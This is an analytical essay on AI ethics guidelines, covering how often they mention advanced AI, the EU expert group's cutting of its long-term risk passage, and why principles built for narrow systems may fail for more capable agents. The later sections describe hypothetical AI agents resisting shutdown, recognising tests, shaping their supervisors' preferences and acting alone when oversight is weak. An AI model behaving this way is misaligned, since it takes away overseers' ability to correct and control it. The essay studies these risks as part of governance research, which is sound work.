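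Their statement about the materials is more plausible, but it also has an exception, because their list includes the IEEE's first draft of *Ethically Aligned Design*, which has a chapter on AGI. Some of the documents that don't mention AGI, such as the United States Privacy Act of 1974, would not be expected to.

The software is better evidence. Most of the tools that Tidjon and Khomh found deal with fairness and bias, and a few with explaining a model's decisions or protecting data. In 2022, a developer could check a model for bias with any of several free programs, including IBM's AI Fairness 360. Tidjon and Khomh found no tools for controllability, meaning tools to check that people could keep a model under control.

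Hagendorff noticed a similar pattern in the guidelines themselves. The values they mention most often, such as accountability, privacy and fairness, are those for which engineers had developed or could develop technical fixes. Hagendorff suggested that this reflects a "male-dominated justice ethics", which approaches moral problems by calculation and neglects care and wider relationships. A simpler explanation may be that drafters favoured problems engineers could solve, or that engineers built fairness tools because so many people were asking for fairness. In either case, guidelines were less likely to cover advanced AI, because there were few tools for addressing it and few people asking for them.

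### Which version of the criticism the counts support

Some principle sets do mention advanced AI, so critics who cite Hagendorff for the claim that none do are repeating an error. Most of the sets published up to 2018 probably don't mention it, given how generous Zeng and colleagues' search was. Hagendorff's corrected sample is compatible with this but doesn't prove it, because five is only the minimum number of sets in the sample that mention advanced AI. He also chose documents that had been prominent in international debate, and the codes of less prominent companies may well mention advanced AI less often.

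A more serious complaint is that the mentions lack the detail needed to guide anyone, and none of these counts tests it. Under Zeng and colleagues' rule, a document that used the word "superintelligence" once would get the same credit for covering the topic as one with a chapter of recommendations. Testing the complaint would require recording whether a clause specifies who must act and what they must do.

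The counts also mostly cover old documents. Jobin and colleagues stopped collecting in April 2019, and most of the documents that Corrêa and colleagues reviewed come from the same boom years. The counts are therefore reasonable evidence of what drafters wrote then, but weak evidence of anything written since chatbots came into wide use.

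## Why did the European Union's expert group cut its passage on long-term risks?

The EU expert group cut most of its passage on long-term risks because it worked by consensus and its members could not agree that general AI and conscious machines were realistic dangers. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz and a member of the group, blamed industry. Industry pressure explains the removal of "red lines" from the same document well, but the strongest opponents of the long-term passage were reportedly two academics. Part of the passage survived, contrary to some accounts.

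### The passage in the draft

The European Commission set up the group in June 2018 and wanted a first draft by the end of the year. The group, known as the AI HLEG, published its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) on 18 December. The first chapter ended with five "critical concerns". Four involved technology that existed or was under development: identifying people without their consent, AI that passes for human, public authorities scoring citizens, and lethal autonomous weapons. The fifth, section 5.5, was titled "Potential longer-term concerns".

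At the top of the list, the group warned that its members disagreed about how much concern these areas deserved. It added a second warning at section 5.5, which it called "highly controversial", and asked the public for views.

In a single paragraph, the group wrote that all AI was still domain-specific and needed skilled people to set its targets, but that people looking further ahead could identify concerns that were "by their very nature speculative". Such scenarios might be very unlikely, but the harm could in some cases be very high, so the group wanted to keep considering them and invest in reducing the uncertainty about them.

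The passage gave three examples, each with a footnote. The first was artificial consciousness, meaning AI with subjective experience, which could create a great deal of suffering and might require people to grant some machines rights. The second was an artificial moral agent, which reaches its own moral judgements and acts on them. If a hospital system decided for itself which patients deserved treatment, for example, it would be hard to say which human was responsible for the result. The third was general AI that improves itself without supervision by building more powerful successors. Even if its designers had carefully given it human values, there would be no guarantee that its successors kept them.

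Only the last example is clearly about losing control of AI, while the first is largely about harm to machines. Putting them together made the section easier to attack, since someone who took self-improving AI seriously might still object to rights for software. The section also contained very few demands, and the closest to a rule was a remark in the footnote on self-improving AI that such research should adhere to safety conditions.

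Metzinger probably had a large part in the section's wording. *No red lines*, a German news report by Klöver and Fanta that the non-profit AlgorithmWatch republished in English, credits the section's warnings to "Metzinger and others". The draft's unusual phrase "epistemic indeterminacy" is also a heading in a commentary Metzinger published in 2025.

### The consultation

The public had until 1 February 2019 to respond, and more than 500 people and organisations did. Nathalie Smuha, a lawyer who coordinated the group for the Commission, recounts in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that the comments agreed on some points. For instance, several commenters wanted guidance for cases where two principles conflict, and the group added a section on trade-offs.

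Commenters disagreed about whether to mention AGI and artificial moral agents and how to describe them, which Smuha calls "the most blatant example" of a lack of consensus. The group's own members were divided in the same way. Smuha doesn't say how many people took each side, so we can't tell from her account whether most of the public wanted the section removed.

The Center for Data Innovation, a research institute with staff in Washington and Brussels that promotes policies favouring the use of data and AI, wanted the section removed. Its *Recommendations to the EU High Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* called concerns such as AGI so speculative that they were "closer to science fiction than science". It quoted Max Versace, the head of a robotics company, who thought a scientist was as likely to build Skynet, the murderous computer network of the *Terminator* films, as someone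 was to accidentally build the space station out of Lego. If the group kept the section, the center wanted a similar one on the long-term benefits of AI.

This was one of many objections. The center found the whole draft too negative and wanted the group to drop its requirements for transparency and explainability, its demand that people should know when they are dealing with a machine, and its position on autonomous weapons. The center seems to have read section 5.5 hastily, because it described the section as something the group was still planning to add.

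Two of the center's other comments fit poorly with its dismissal of AGI. It complained that the group's definition of AI did not distinguish narrow AI from AGI, a distinction that would have helped readers see which kind the guidelines were about. It also pointed out that many companies were trying to build machine learning systems that build other machine learning systems, citing Google's AutoML as an example. AutoML is very far from general AI that redesigns itself, but companies were already pursuing a modest version of that idea commercially.

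Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about the risks of advanced AI, was on the other side. He commented on the draft in January 2019 and later helped Metzinger prepare some text for the guidelines. Häggström (2019) reports in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* that none of this text reached the final version. He doesn't say what it was about, but he shares Metzinger's disappointment with the result and quotes his complaint that the real substance on long-term risks "has been destroyed".

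The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge was a more obvious ally for section 5.5 but gave it less help. Avin and Belfield did not discuss the section in *Response to the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence*, which they wrote on the centre's behalf. They praised the requirements for robustness and safety and suggested further methods, such as "red teaming", in which experts attack a system to find its weaknesses. Most of their suggestions came from a report on how criminals, terrorists and rogue states might misuse AI over the next five years. They may have thought the group was more likely to accept practical security measures. Some of these measures, such as monitoring the hardware, data and talent that go into AI, could also be useful against advanced AI.

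### What survived in the final text

On 18 and 19 March 2019, the group held its last meeting before the guidelines were adopted. Smuha reports that members argued about AGI and artificial moral agents until the last hour of that meeting. Metzinger's slides, which the European Parliament put online, give 20 March as the group's deadline for delivering the guidelines. The final version appeared on 8 April as the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019).

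| | Draft, December 2018 | Final text, April 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Position | End of the first chapter, on ethical purpose | Near the end of the document, after the assessment list |
| Examples | Three, in the main text | In a footnote only, with superintelligence added |
| Explanation of the dangers | A footnote on each example | None |
| Proposed response | Keep the risks in view and invest in reducing uncertainty | Keep the risks in view and assess them regularly |
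| Disagreement | A notice that members had not agreed | A remark in the footnote that many people find the examples unrealistic |

Klöver and Fanta write that the section "disappeared completely" apart from a hint in a footnote. This is an overstatement, since the main text still has a short paragraph under the old heading, which calls for "regular assessments of these topics". The footnote they quote begins "While some of us think", which places the disagreement inside the group, but the official footnote refers only to "some". The wording may have changed when the quotation was translated into German and back.

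Still, the group removed most of what made the passage informative. The draft briefly explained how a self-improving system might lose the values its designers gave it. The final text instead notes that some people worry about AGI and many others don't. It doesn't specify who must carry out the regular assessments or when the first is due. The complaint that sets of principles mention advanced AI without enough detail to guide anyone therefore applies much more strongly to the published guidelines than to the draft.

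Smuha writes that members widely accepted the importance of assessing long-term risks but disputed whether those risks included AGI and artificial moral agents. So the group kept the general point in the main text and moved the disputed examples to a footnote.

Both versions start from the premise that AI was still domain-specific. General-purpose chatbots overturned that premise within four years.

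### Who wanted it out?

Klöver and Fanta report that two members, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, threatened to withdraw if the long-term concerns stayed in. Dignum, a professor at Umeå University in Sweden, works on responsible AI. Floridi is the philosopher who, with Cowls, grouped AI principles under five headings.

The claim needs some caution because it may come from people who lost the argument. Klöver and Fanta interviewed Metzinger and other members but do not say which of them described the threat, and they include no response from Dignum or Floridi. The claim is plausible in Floridi's case, because he had already argued in print that fears of superintelligence were misplaced.

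If Floridi did threaten to leave, the group had reason to take it seriously. The draft's chapter on ethical principles repeatedly cited a framework by Floridi and colleagues, so his departure would have embarrassed the group. The rules of procedure also gave leverage to any member prepared to leave. The group had to adopt its documents by consensus and could vote only if consensus failed, and any member could refuse to sign and publish a dissenting opinion instead. The group had 52 members and a deadline the next day, and cutting a paragraph that imposed no duties on anyone was an easy way to keep it together.

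Metzinger could have used the same threat to keep the passage, but he signed, as did every other member, and nobody wrote a dissenting opinion. The first page of the guidelines states that members did not necessarily agree with every statement in them. This disclaimer made it easier for both sides to accept the compromise.

Metzinger attributes the cut to the group's membership. In his slides, he counts 23 members from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society, with only four philosophers among the 52. Klöver and Fanta count lobbying associations together with the companies and arrive at 26, half of the group. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, another member, told them that the industry participants were keen to play down the risks of AI.

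Half of the seats would have been more than enough to block a text that required consensus. However, Smuha notes that on the most controversial points, including AGI, the dividing lines often "did not at all reflect the stakeholder groups", so some people from companies probably wanted the passage and some academics opposed it. Smuha had coordinated the group and defends its work throughout her article, so she had a reason to play down industry's influence. But Klöver and Fanta, whose report is otherwise very critical of industry, agree with her on the central point.

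It is also unclear what companies stood to gain from the cut. A firm that sells face recognition would lose business if Europe declared the technology off limits, but it would lose little from a paragraph about conscious machines. The best argument for a commercial motive is the Center for Data Innovation's worry that a negative tone would put people off AI. That worry could explain why some companies were glad to see the passage shrink, but it seems too weak to explain a dispute that lasted until the final hour.

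Floridi was sceptical about superintelligence before Google created the ethics board that Klöver and Fanta say he had recently been willing to join. His willingness to join is therefore poor evidence that he was acting for the company, and so a weak link between the two explanations.

The most likely explanation is that the experts sincerely disagreed, and that the consensus rule and the deadline led them to reduce the passage to a footnote. The episode is more useful than many others for judging the wider criticism of AI principles, because the drafters discussed advanced AI at length and several of them decided that it did not belong. In many other cases, nobody knows whether the drafters left it out deliberately or never thought of it.

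### The separate dispute over "red lines"

Accounts of the guidelines often fail to distinguish the long-term passage from the "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, were responsible for defining the red lines. They held several workshops and chose subjects including research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring, automatic identification by face recognition, and covert AI systems. These four correspond to the first four critical concerns in the draft.

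According to Metzinger, the industry members then pressed the group to remove the term from the document. Klöver and Fanta found neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable" in the final version. Pachl gave them a similar account and singled out Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, who heads Digitaleurope, a lobbying association whose members include Google, Apple and Microsoft. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment.

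The evidence against industry is much stronger here. Two members from different organisations described the same pressure, and companies had an obvious reason to object, since red lines could have ruled out products they sold or planned to sell.

The timing also differed. The December 2018 draft already listed these subjects as "critical concerns", so the milder label predated the consultation, whereas members were still arguing about AGI in March. Metzinger also separated the two complaints in his slides, listing the missing red lines under one heading and AGI and artificial consciousness under another, for unsolved issues.

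Metzinger went too far when he told Klöver and Fanta that the document no longer contained any non-negotiable principles. As Smuha points out, the final text treats some fundamental rights, such as human dignity, as absolute. It also says that developers should not go ahead with a system in its current form if no ethically acceptable trade-off exists. But developers must judge for themselves whether a given system is unacceptable, whereas a list of forbidden uses would have settled some cases in advance.

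Several of the red-line subjects soon came back. In June 2019 the same 52 experts used their second report, on policy and investment, to oppose mass surveillance, lethal weapons and the scoring of citizens, as reported in Agence Europe's *Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence takes a position on sensitive issues*. In the report, they also called on the EU to explore binding rules on the critical concerns.

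### "Ethics washing" and Metzinger's later views

Metzinger's best-known criticism of the process is the charge of "ethics washing", which he defined in his slides as organising ethical debates to delay, avoid or replace regulation. He repeated the charge to university leaders in Paris, where he said that corporations had made an "industry" of it, according to Times Higher Education.

He was less hostile to the guidelines themselves than this suggests. In an April 2019 article, excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he called them "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague" and "a compromise of which I am not proud", but also the best in the world on the subject.

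Some evidence suggests that the guidelines delayed work on regulation. Klöver and Fanta report that the group interrupted its discussion of laws in November 2018 because it feared the guidelines would be late, and they thought the interruption suited Digitaleurope well. But the delay was short. The group had promised its policy recommendations for May 2019 and published them on 26 June. Smuha adds that the Commission had explicitly asked for non-binding guidelines, so critics who blamed the experts for writing them were blaming the wrong people. The EU later passed a binding law, the AI Act, which suggests that the guidelines were not a lasting substitute for regulation.

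The charge also has little bearing on section 5.5, because cutting a sentence about the possible dangers of AGI did not change the prospects for a law.

Metzinger had his own interest in the matter because he represented the European University Association on the group. His slides proposed spending 12.5% of the investment on a European ethics hub and a network across the universities, which would have moved both the debate and some of the money from industry to the institutions he represented. This interest doesn't make his account of the meetings wrong.

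A year later, he mainly criticized the Commission. In *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background, Metzinger and fellow member Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher at the University of Vienna, complained that the Commission had written its 2020 White Paper on AI without direct input from the group. They concluded that the few ethicists among the 52 members had been "nothing but a fig leaf". Their list of omissions included autonomous weapons and the training of ethicists, but not AGI or artificial consciousness. Metzinger had been the passage's main defender, but long-term risks were evidently not his most urgent complaint in 2020.

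Metzinger (2025) returned to the subject in *Applied ethics*, a commentary published that October in the journal *Frontiers in Science*. He writes that in 2019 "overconfident experts and industrial lobbyists" still dismissed the topic of artificial consciousness, and adds, "Now it is everywhere". He blames experts as well as lobbyists here, which is closer to the explanation that the other evidence supports.

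The popularity of a topic doesn't show that the danger is real, and Metzinger doesn't claim that any machine is conscious. As in the 2018 draft, he stresses that there is no widely accepted theory of consciousness. He cites the philosophers Jeff Sebo and Robert Long, who argue that the chance of some AI being conscious by 2030 is well above one in a thousand, and that people should take even smaller chances into account. Their reasoning is the same as in section 5.5, but they add a number.

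He thinks the most immediate danger is a different one, "social hallucinations", in which many people come to believe that AI systems are conscious when they very probably are not. He suggests banning chatbots from calling themselves "I". The closest warning in the 2018 draft was in the section on AI that passes for human, where the group mentioned that people who confuse machines with humans may become attached to them.

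## Why would principles written for narrow systems fail for more capable ones?

Principles written for narrow systems would fail for more capable ones mainly because the checks people use to comply with them would stop working. A bank can test its loan software, fix it and test it again, and its staff understand lending at least as well as the software does. If a system is more capable than its supervisors, the bank may not be able to rely on either repeated testing or its staff's understanding. Most principles are worded broadly enough to cover such a system, so much of the dispute is about whether broad wording helps when nobody knows how to comply with it.

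Critics rarely set out their argument step by step. Pieced together from several of them, it goes roughly like this:

1. Advanced AI may arrive while today's principles are still in force.
2. Its failures could be vast and irreversible.
3. Principles made for narrow systems do not prevent such failures.
4. Preparing for advanced AI takes years.
5. So principle sets should address it now.

The first premise is a forecast, and experts disagree about it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, defends the fourth premise in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019). He argues that if astronomers found an asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start on a solution, because nobody could know in advance how long the work would take. This is a good argument for starting research but a weaker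 one for rewriting principles, since the EU expert group produced its guidelines in ten months. However, a principle may also help to get the research funded.

The conclusion depends most on the second and third premises. If ordinary principles already prevented vast failures, they would need no additions, however soon advanced AI arrived. And if the failures were reversible, people could amend the principles after the first bad failure, as they do with the rules for most technologies.

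### Checking a system case by case

*The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom and Yudkowsky, 2014) starts with the example of a bank that uses machine learning to recommend mortgage applications for approval. A rejected applicant sues the bank for racial discrimination, and the bank replies that the algorithm isn't given applicants' race. But the algorithm's approval rate for black applicants has been falling, and when ten apparently equally qualified people apply as a test, it accepts the white applicants and rejects the black ones. If the algorithm is simple, such as a decision tree, an auditor may discover that it penalises people who have lived in poor areas, but finding the reason may be nearly impossible if it is a complicated neural network.

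Bostrom and Yudkowsky use cases like this to derive a list of requirements for any algorithm that takes over a social task, including transparency, predictability, resistance to manipulation and a person who answers for mistakes. The sets of AI principles published in the following years contain similar lists. They think the requirements suit mortgage software but have doubts about applying them to systems that work in many fields at once.

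Engineers usually make a device safe by imagining what could happen inside it. The designers of a nuclear reactor plan for failing valves and overheating cores and make each event harmless. The designer of a toaster plans only for bread, so a cloth in the toaster may catch fire. This method works only if the designers can list the situations in advance, but a general AI would have to act safely in thousands of situations that neither its designers nor its users had thought of.

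The programmers of Deep Blue, the chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, could not foresee its moves, because a program limited to moves they had chosen themselves would have played no better than they did. They were still justifiably confident that its moves would tend to lead to winning positions. Developers of a general AI would need similar confidence that its actions, whatever they turn out to be, will not harm people. Bostrom and Yudkowsky compare this to an engineer who has no idea whether an aeroplane will flap its wings or fill itself with helium, but promises that it will be very safe. They admit that this sounds bad, but can't see what other guarantee would be possible. Developers could not verify the system's behaviour in every situation, so they would have to verify what it is trying to do.

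The Deep Blue example also shows that whether case-by-case checking is adequate does not depend neatly on whether a system is narrow or general. Deep Blue could only play chess, and its moves were unpredictable, but this was not a concern because the worst it could do was lose a game. A closed environment makes case-by-case checking work, or makes its failure harmless. General-purpose chatbots have operated outside closed environments for years. Tests of them inevitably miss some faults, which is tolerable as long as people can correct the consequences.

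### Is one failure enough?

The best-known argument that people could not correct the failures of more capable systems comes from Roman Yampolskiy, who wanted safety researchers to plan for the worst case. In *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016) compare AI safety with computer security. Their timeline of AI failures from 1959 to 2016 includes a filter that let adult content through, a chatbot that became abusive and a factory robot that killed a man. They generalise from these failures that an AI designed to do something will eventually fail to do it.

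Such failures are usually tolerable with narrow AI, they write. Somebody loses money, privacy or perhaps their life, but the developers get another chance. With superintelligence, "you only have one chance to succeed". Software companies often release an almost finished product to volunteers who report its faults, but doing this with a superintelligence would be reckless.

Many principles rely on people being able to learn from a system's mistakes. The OECD's *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)*, an explanation of its safety principle, recommends traceability partly because it can help "to prevent future mistakes". A bank that keeps records of its data and decisions can find out why it wrongly refused some applicants and avoid doing so again. If a system's first serious mistake killed everyone, nobody would be left to use its records.

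The irreversibility claim has three weaknesses. The first is that the timeline includes the Soviet early-warning system that wrongly reported a nuclear attack in 1983. That system was narrow, and a war started by its mistake would have been about as irreversible as anything on the list. The officer on duty judged the alarm to be false, so no war followed. As Dan Weld argued, the danger depends heavily on what a system can affect, so principles for narrow systems would already need to deal with irreversible harm.

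Secondly, the argument supports a stronger conclusion than most critics want. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker hold that every security system eventually fails. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) adds that a hardware fault, such as a short circuit, could introduce a bug after the design is finished. It also says that an AI may be unable to prove itself or its successors safe, because Löb's theorem implies that a consistent formal system can't prove in general that its own proofs are sound. If every safeguard eventually fails and one failure is fatal, no principle could make superintelligence safe, and a clause about it would be pointless unless it prohibited building one. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker come close to accepting this. They call every step towards a friendly superintelligence impossible and think narrow AI could provide most of the benefits, but they see no practical way to enforce a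 ban.

The third weakness is their assumption that safety is all or nothing. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) expects no single moment when AI "exceeds human intelligence", because its abilities are so uneven. Developers will therefore probably see many failures of partly superhuman systems before they build one that people can't correct. It is uncertain how much they could learn from those failures. A system that accepts correction because it can't avoid it provides little evidence of what it would do if it could.

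Bostrom and Yudkowsky are more hopeful than Yampolskiy that a good design would last. Gandhi, they write, would not knowingly take a pill that made him want to kill people, and most machines able to rewrite themselves would probably keep their goals for the same reason. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker expect a superintelligence to examine its goodwill towards people and perhaps discard it as a bias, as some people raised to serve God give up their faith. Requirements that developers must meet before they switch a system on are much more useful if its first design tends to last.

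The second premise still holds despite these objections because it is only the claim that failures *could* be irreversible. That seems right for any system that can resist correction. The premise does not require every failure to be fatal, or advanced AI to be the only technology with this problem.

### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

*Human Compatible* (Russell, 2019) explains why a capable system might resist correction without any malice or fault in its programming. In what Russell calls the standard model of AI, people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine finds the best way to achieve it. He argues that this is safe only if the objective is complete and correct, or if people can easily reset the machine. Loan software meets the second condition, because a bank that trains it to predict who will repay, and forgets to account for discrimination, can retrain it when the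 statistics look wrong.

Russell's example of a narrow system is a self-driving car. If a passenger tells it to reach the airport as fast as possible and it follows the instruction literally, it will drive at 180 miles per hour. If the passenger adds that it must obey the speed limit, it will accelerate and brake as hard as it can and swerve through traffic. Fixing one omission in the instructions exposes another. Engineers can find most of these omissions by testing the car in simulators, or on roads with a professional driver ready to take over. But Russell writes that for superintelligent systems with a global impact, "there are no simulators and no do-overs".

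Russell imagines a superintelligence with a noble goal, to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It reads the medical literature within hours, thinks of millions of possible drugs and gives every living person several kinds of tumour to test the drugs. Its instructions did not rule this out. He points out that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead" and, like the IEEE committee, expects such a machine to protect itself whatever its goal.

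The roboticist Rodney Brooks objects that a program clever enough to subvert society would have to understand that it was causing problems for people. Russell replies in his 2019 article that it might well understand this, but the problems would be "none of its concern" if its objective left them out. Brooks's objection has become more natural since then, because language models are good at working out what people mean by a loosely worded request. A chatbot asked about curing cancer doesn't suggest giving everyone tumours. But Russell's reply already allows for a machine that understands people. A system that understands what people want may still not act on it, so its developers have to establish separately whether it does.

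Russell also gives the present-day example of social media algorithms, which choose what people see in order to maximise clicks. He argues that they learned to change users' opinions because people with extreme views click more predictably. *Human Compatible* lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences, while his later essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* makes only the much safer claim that the effect "may be contributing" to polarisation. If he is even partly right, a simple narrow system with billions of users can do damage that is hard to undo. This supports his theory about objectives, but it weakens the idea that the trouble starts only when machines become more capable than people.

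### Zheng's tour of the UNESCO principles

Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Yampolskiy and Russell write mostly about systems and seldom about particular principles. Wen Zheng's essay does the reverse and takes five of UNESCO's principles in turn. (The introduction to the essay also mentions the Turing Institute, but Zheng does not go on to discuss anything the institute wrote.)

Zheng objects that even doctors can't keep to "do no harm," and that an AGI could not foresee every consequence of its actions either. Medicine has kept the rule for centuries despite doctors' mistakes, so this is a poor reason to think it useless. Zheng then raises a better question, close to Russell's, about how people would explain harm to an entity that has no body and nothing to fear except being switched off.

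On accountability, Zheng compares AGI to a toddler who could spread mischief across the world in minutes. Parents who fail to control a child face consequences, but a whole team builds an AGI, and it is unclear whether each member would be to blame for what the AGI did after reflecting on its own actions. On transparency, Zheng expects that no one will understand the first AGI, in which case the principle would only require its makers to admit that they don't understand it. On human oversight, Zheng objects that UNESCO gives no clear guidance on how much people should be involved, or in what way.

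That last complaint applies just as much to loan software. UNESCO's list, as it appears in the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Appendix* on international principles, also includes fairness, sustainability and privacy, which Zheng leaves out. Fairness would have been a useful test, since it is less obvious that an AGI would defeat it. Zheng ends by calling for a new framework that prioritises human well-being, social harmony and equal sharing of benefits. These values are at least as general as the ones Zheng criticises, and it is hard to see how they would stop a machine that the UNESCO principles could not.

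### Five principles applied to two systems

Bostrom and Yudkowsky suggest a more systematic way to test the third premise. They warn against mistaking "mid-level ethical principles" for basic moral truths, because everyday rules depend on factual conditions that people seldom state. In their example, a society that includes beings able to reproduce very rapidly might have to change rules that work well today. One can test AI principles the same way, by finding the conditions that make each one work and checking whether they still hold.

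The table does the first half for a bank's loan-scoring software.

| Principle | The bank's check | What the check presupposes |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | A manager can overrule the software | The manager can tell when it is wrong, and it can't interfere |
| Transparency | An auditor traces the facts that lowered a score | Someone can follow the true explanation |
| Accountability | A named manager answers for wrong refusals, and the bank compensates the applicant | The harm is small enough to make good |
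| Safety testing | Staff run the software on past loans | Future cases resemble past ones, and a failed test costs little |
| Fairness | Staff submit matched applications from different ethnic groups | The decision is of a known kind, with an agreed idea of equal treatment |

Suppose the same bank hands its whole lending business to an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks by itself. The agent sets interest rates, writes its own software, raises money from investors and negotiates with regulators. It is better at all of this than anyone at the bank, and its objective is to increase lending profits over ten years.

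Greater capability weakens the principle of human oversight most. Oversight has problems even with loan software. Bostrom and Yudkowsky point out that an official who would take the blame for a bad override has every reason to leave the computer's decision alone. But a manager who reads the file can at least see that the software has misjudged a customer, as the Soviet officer could see that an attack was implausible. The same manager may be unable to tell whether the agent's ten-year plan is brilliant or disastrous. The agent also talks to its supervisors every day and could influence what they want. Russell has this worry about machines in general, because changing people's preferences may be easier than satisfying them.

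Russell proposes building machines that are uncertain about what people want and learn it from their behaviour. In his essay on the problem of control, he reports a mathematical result that, under certain assumptions, such a machine never has a reason to stop people from switching it off. For example, suppose the agent is considering a plan that is equally likely to be worth +10 or −6 to the bank, and only the manager knows which. If the agent goes ahead without asking, the plan is worth 2 on average (half of 10 minus half of 6). If it lets the manager stop the plan, the manager will allow the good version and block the bad one, so the average rises to 5. An agent whose goal is to benefit the bank therefore has no reason to disable its off switch.

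The calculation changes if the manager can't tell the two versions apart. A manager who approves half of the plans at random brings the average down to 1, and the agent would now serve the bank better by acting alone. The basic form of the result assumes that the human knows what is at stake, but a less capable supervisor may not. The agent's uncertainty about goals would make human oversight safer, but it doesn't make up for a supervisor's inability to judge the plans.

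Safety testing fails for the reason Bostrom and Yudkowsky give. The bank has records of past loans but none of an agent running the business in conditions the agent has altered. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker ask what data anyone could use to test a superintelligence, and what would count as an unusual case. An agent that can negotiate with regulators could probably also recognise a test, which loan software can't. The bank could give the agent small responsibilities first and add to them slowly. This would reveal many faults, but not those that appear only when the agent has enough power to make supervision ineffective.

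The transparency principle can fail for narrow systems too, as Bostrom and Yudkowsky's neural network shows. With the agent, the true explanation of a decision may be too long or strange for anyone to check, so the staff would have to rely on the agent's summary. But the bank might not need to follow every decision. Deep Blue's programmers did not understand its moves, but they only needed to know what the moves were for. If researchers could inspect the agent and confirm what it was trying to achieve, that would be more useful than the transparency in most principle sets, which gives customers reasons for individual decisions.

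The bank can still name someone who answers for the agent, and the threat of punishment may make its directors more careful. In that sense accountability weakens less than oversight does, but it is still limited when the harm is very large. A bank can compensate a thousand applicants it wrongly turned down, but it cannot lose more than it owns, so a disaster larger than that costs it nothing extra.

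The fairness check works almost unchanged on the loans, since staff can still send in matched applications and compare the results, provided the agent doesn't spot them. But most of the agent's influence is on savers, rival banks and whole towns, and nobody has an agreed standard of equal treatment for these effects. In *If We Succeed*, Russell lists this among the unsolved problems, asking how a machine should decide when its actions affect more than one person. Any fixed answer would also have drawbacks, because today's idea of fairness may one day look as limited as the moral code of ancient Greece, which accepted slavery. Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine Archimedes building a long-lasting machine that kept to that code.

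So the third premise is partly right. The principles still serve a purpose in every case, some of their checks still work, and much of the difficulty with the agent is a more severe form of the difficulty with the loan software. This fits poorly with Bostrom's view, in *Ethical issues in advanced artificial intelligence* (2006), that the ethical issues of machines far more intelligent than people are "quite distinct" from those of existing automation.

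### The reply that general wording is enough

A defender of the principle sets can accept the whole comparison and still deny that it reveals a fault in them. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) requires AI systems to be safe "throughout their entire lifecycle". Its definition of an AI system, last revised in 2023, covers any machine that works out from its input how to produce outputs that can influence its surroundings. The definition sets no upper limit on capability, and it clearly includes the bank's agent. The OECD wanted a standard "flexible enough to stand the test of time". On this view, a new clause requiring superintelligence to be safe would be redundant.

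Defenders can also argue that the detail belongs outside the principles. The law of negligence requires people to take reasonable care, and courts applied that rule to motor cars without rewriting it. Engineers and regulators can do the same with AI principles, and can revise their standards more often than 40 governments can renegotiate a text. The OECD's explanation of its safety principle allows for stricter standards, recognising that "some risks require a higher standard of prevention". *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) lends this argument some unintended support. It looks for considerations that deserve extra weight in policy on superintelligence, and these are usually considerations that people already accept.

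AI ethics principles also lack detail about less advanced systems. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026), which is about language and search software, argues that principles such as the OECD's and UNESCO's rarely explain how to select data, align a model or monitor it after release. If engineers working on a bank's loan software get no such instructions either, critics can hardly attribute the lack of detail to a neglect of superintelligence.

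The reply works well for two of the five principles, neither of which needs a special clause. "Fairness" covers the agent's effects on towns and savers as well as its loan decisions, though there is no agreed way to apply it. The OECD addresses its principles to all "AI actors", meaning the organisations and people with an active role in a system's life, so the bank and the agent's developer are accountable under the existing wording.

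Principles that call for oversight and safety are harder to apply to more capable systems. In *Human Compatible*, Russell argues that it "would carry no weight" to require that AI systems "must be safe and controllable", because these terms had no precise meaning and engineers had no widely known method for achieving either property. He is not hostile to principles in general, though. He notes that the World Economic Forum had counted nearly 300 separate efforts to write them, names the EU expert group as a prominent example of governments preparing to regulate, and thinks that rules on explaining decisions have some bearing on control.

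His later essay makes the same point about the Vienna Manifesto on Digital Humanism, which calls for technologies shaped "in accordance with human values and needs". Russell agrees with this principle but says people can't fully state their values and needs, so an engineer who wants to obey it doesn't know what to build. Yampolskiy and Fox (2014), in *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, go further and say that proposals to limit AI's harm by constraining its behaviour are misguided. They want a science of safety engineering instead.

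This is also a gap in application, as the defender may answer, but of a different kind. A bank that ignores the fairness principle could apply it tomorrow with methods that other banks use, whereas a developer who wants to keep an agent under the control of less capable people may find that no adequate method exists. Applying the principle would then require solving a research problem, and the important question is what developers may do until it is solved.

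Taken literally, a requirement that systems be safe throughout their lives would bar the bank from using the agent if nobody can show that it is safe. That would be stricter than any of the Asilomar clauses on advanced AI. But the OECD's text is easier to satisfy. It says systems must not pose "unreasonable" risks, and safeguards such as human oversight must be "consistent with the state of the art", though amendments in 2024 describe human control more fully. The second phrase is useful for loan software because good methods exist, and a bank that falls short of them is at fault. If no method exists for supervising the agent, a developer who does as badly as everyone else can claim to have complied.

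The most defensible version of the third premise is that principles made for narrow systems cover advanced AI, but few of them settle who bears the burden of proof when nobody knows how to comply. A principle could settle this without mentioning superintelligence, for instance by barring developers from putting a system into service unless they can show that people are able to stop it. The bank would quickly meet this requirement for its loan software. The requirement would also answer Zheng's complaint about transparency, because an admission of ignorance is a safeguard if it means that the system stays switched off.

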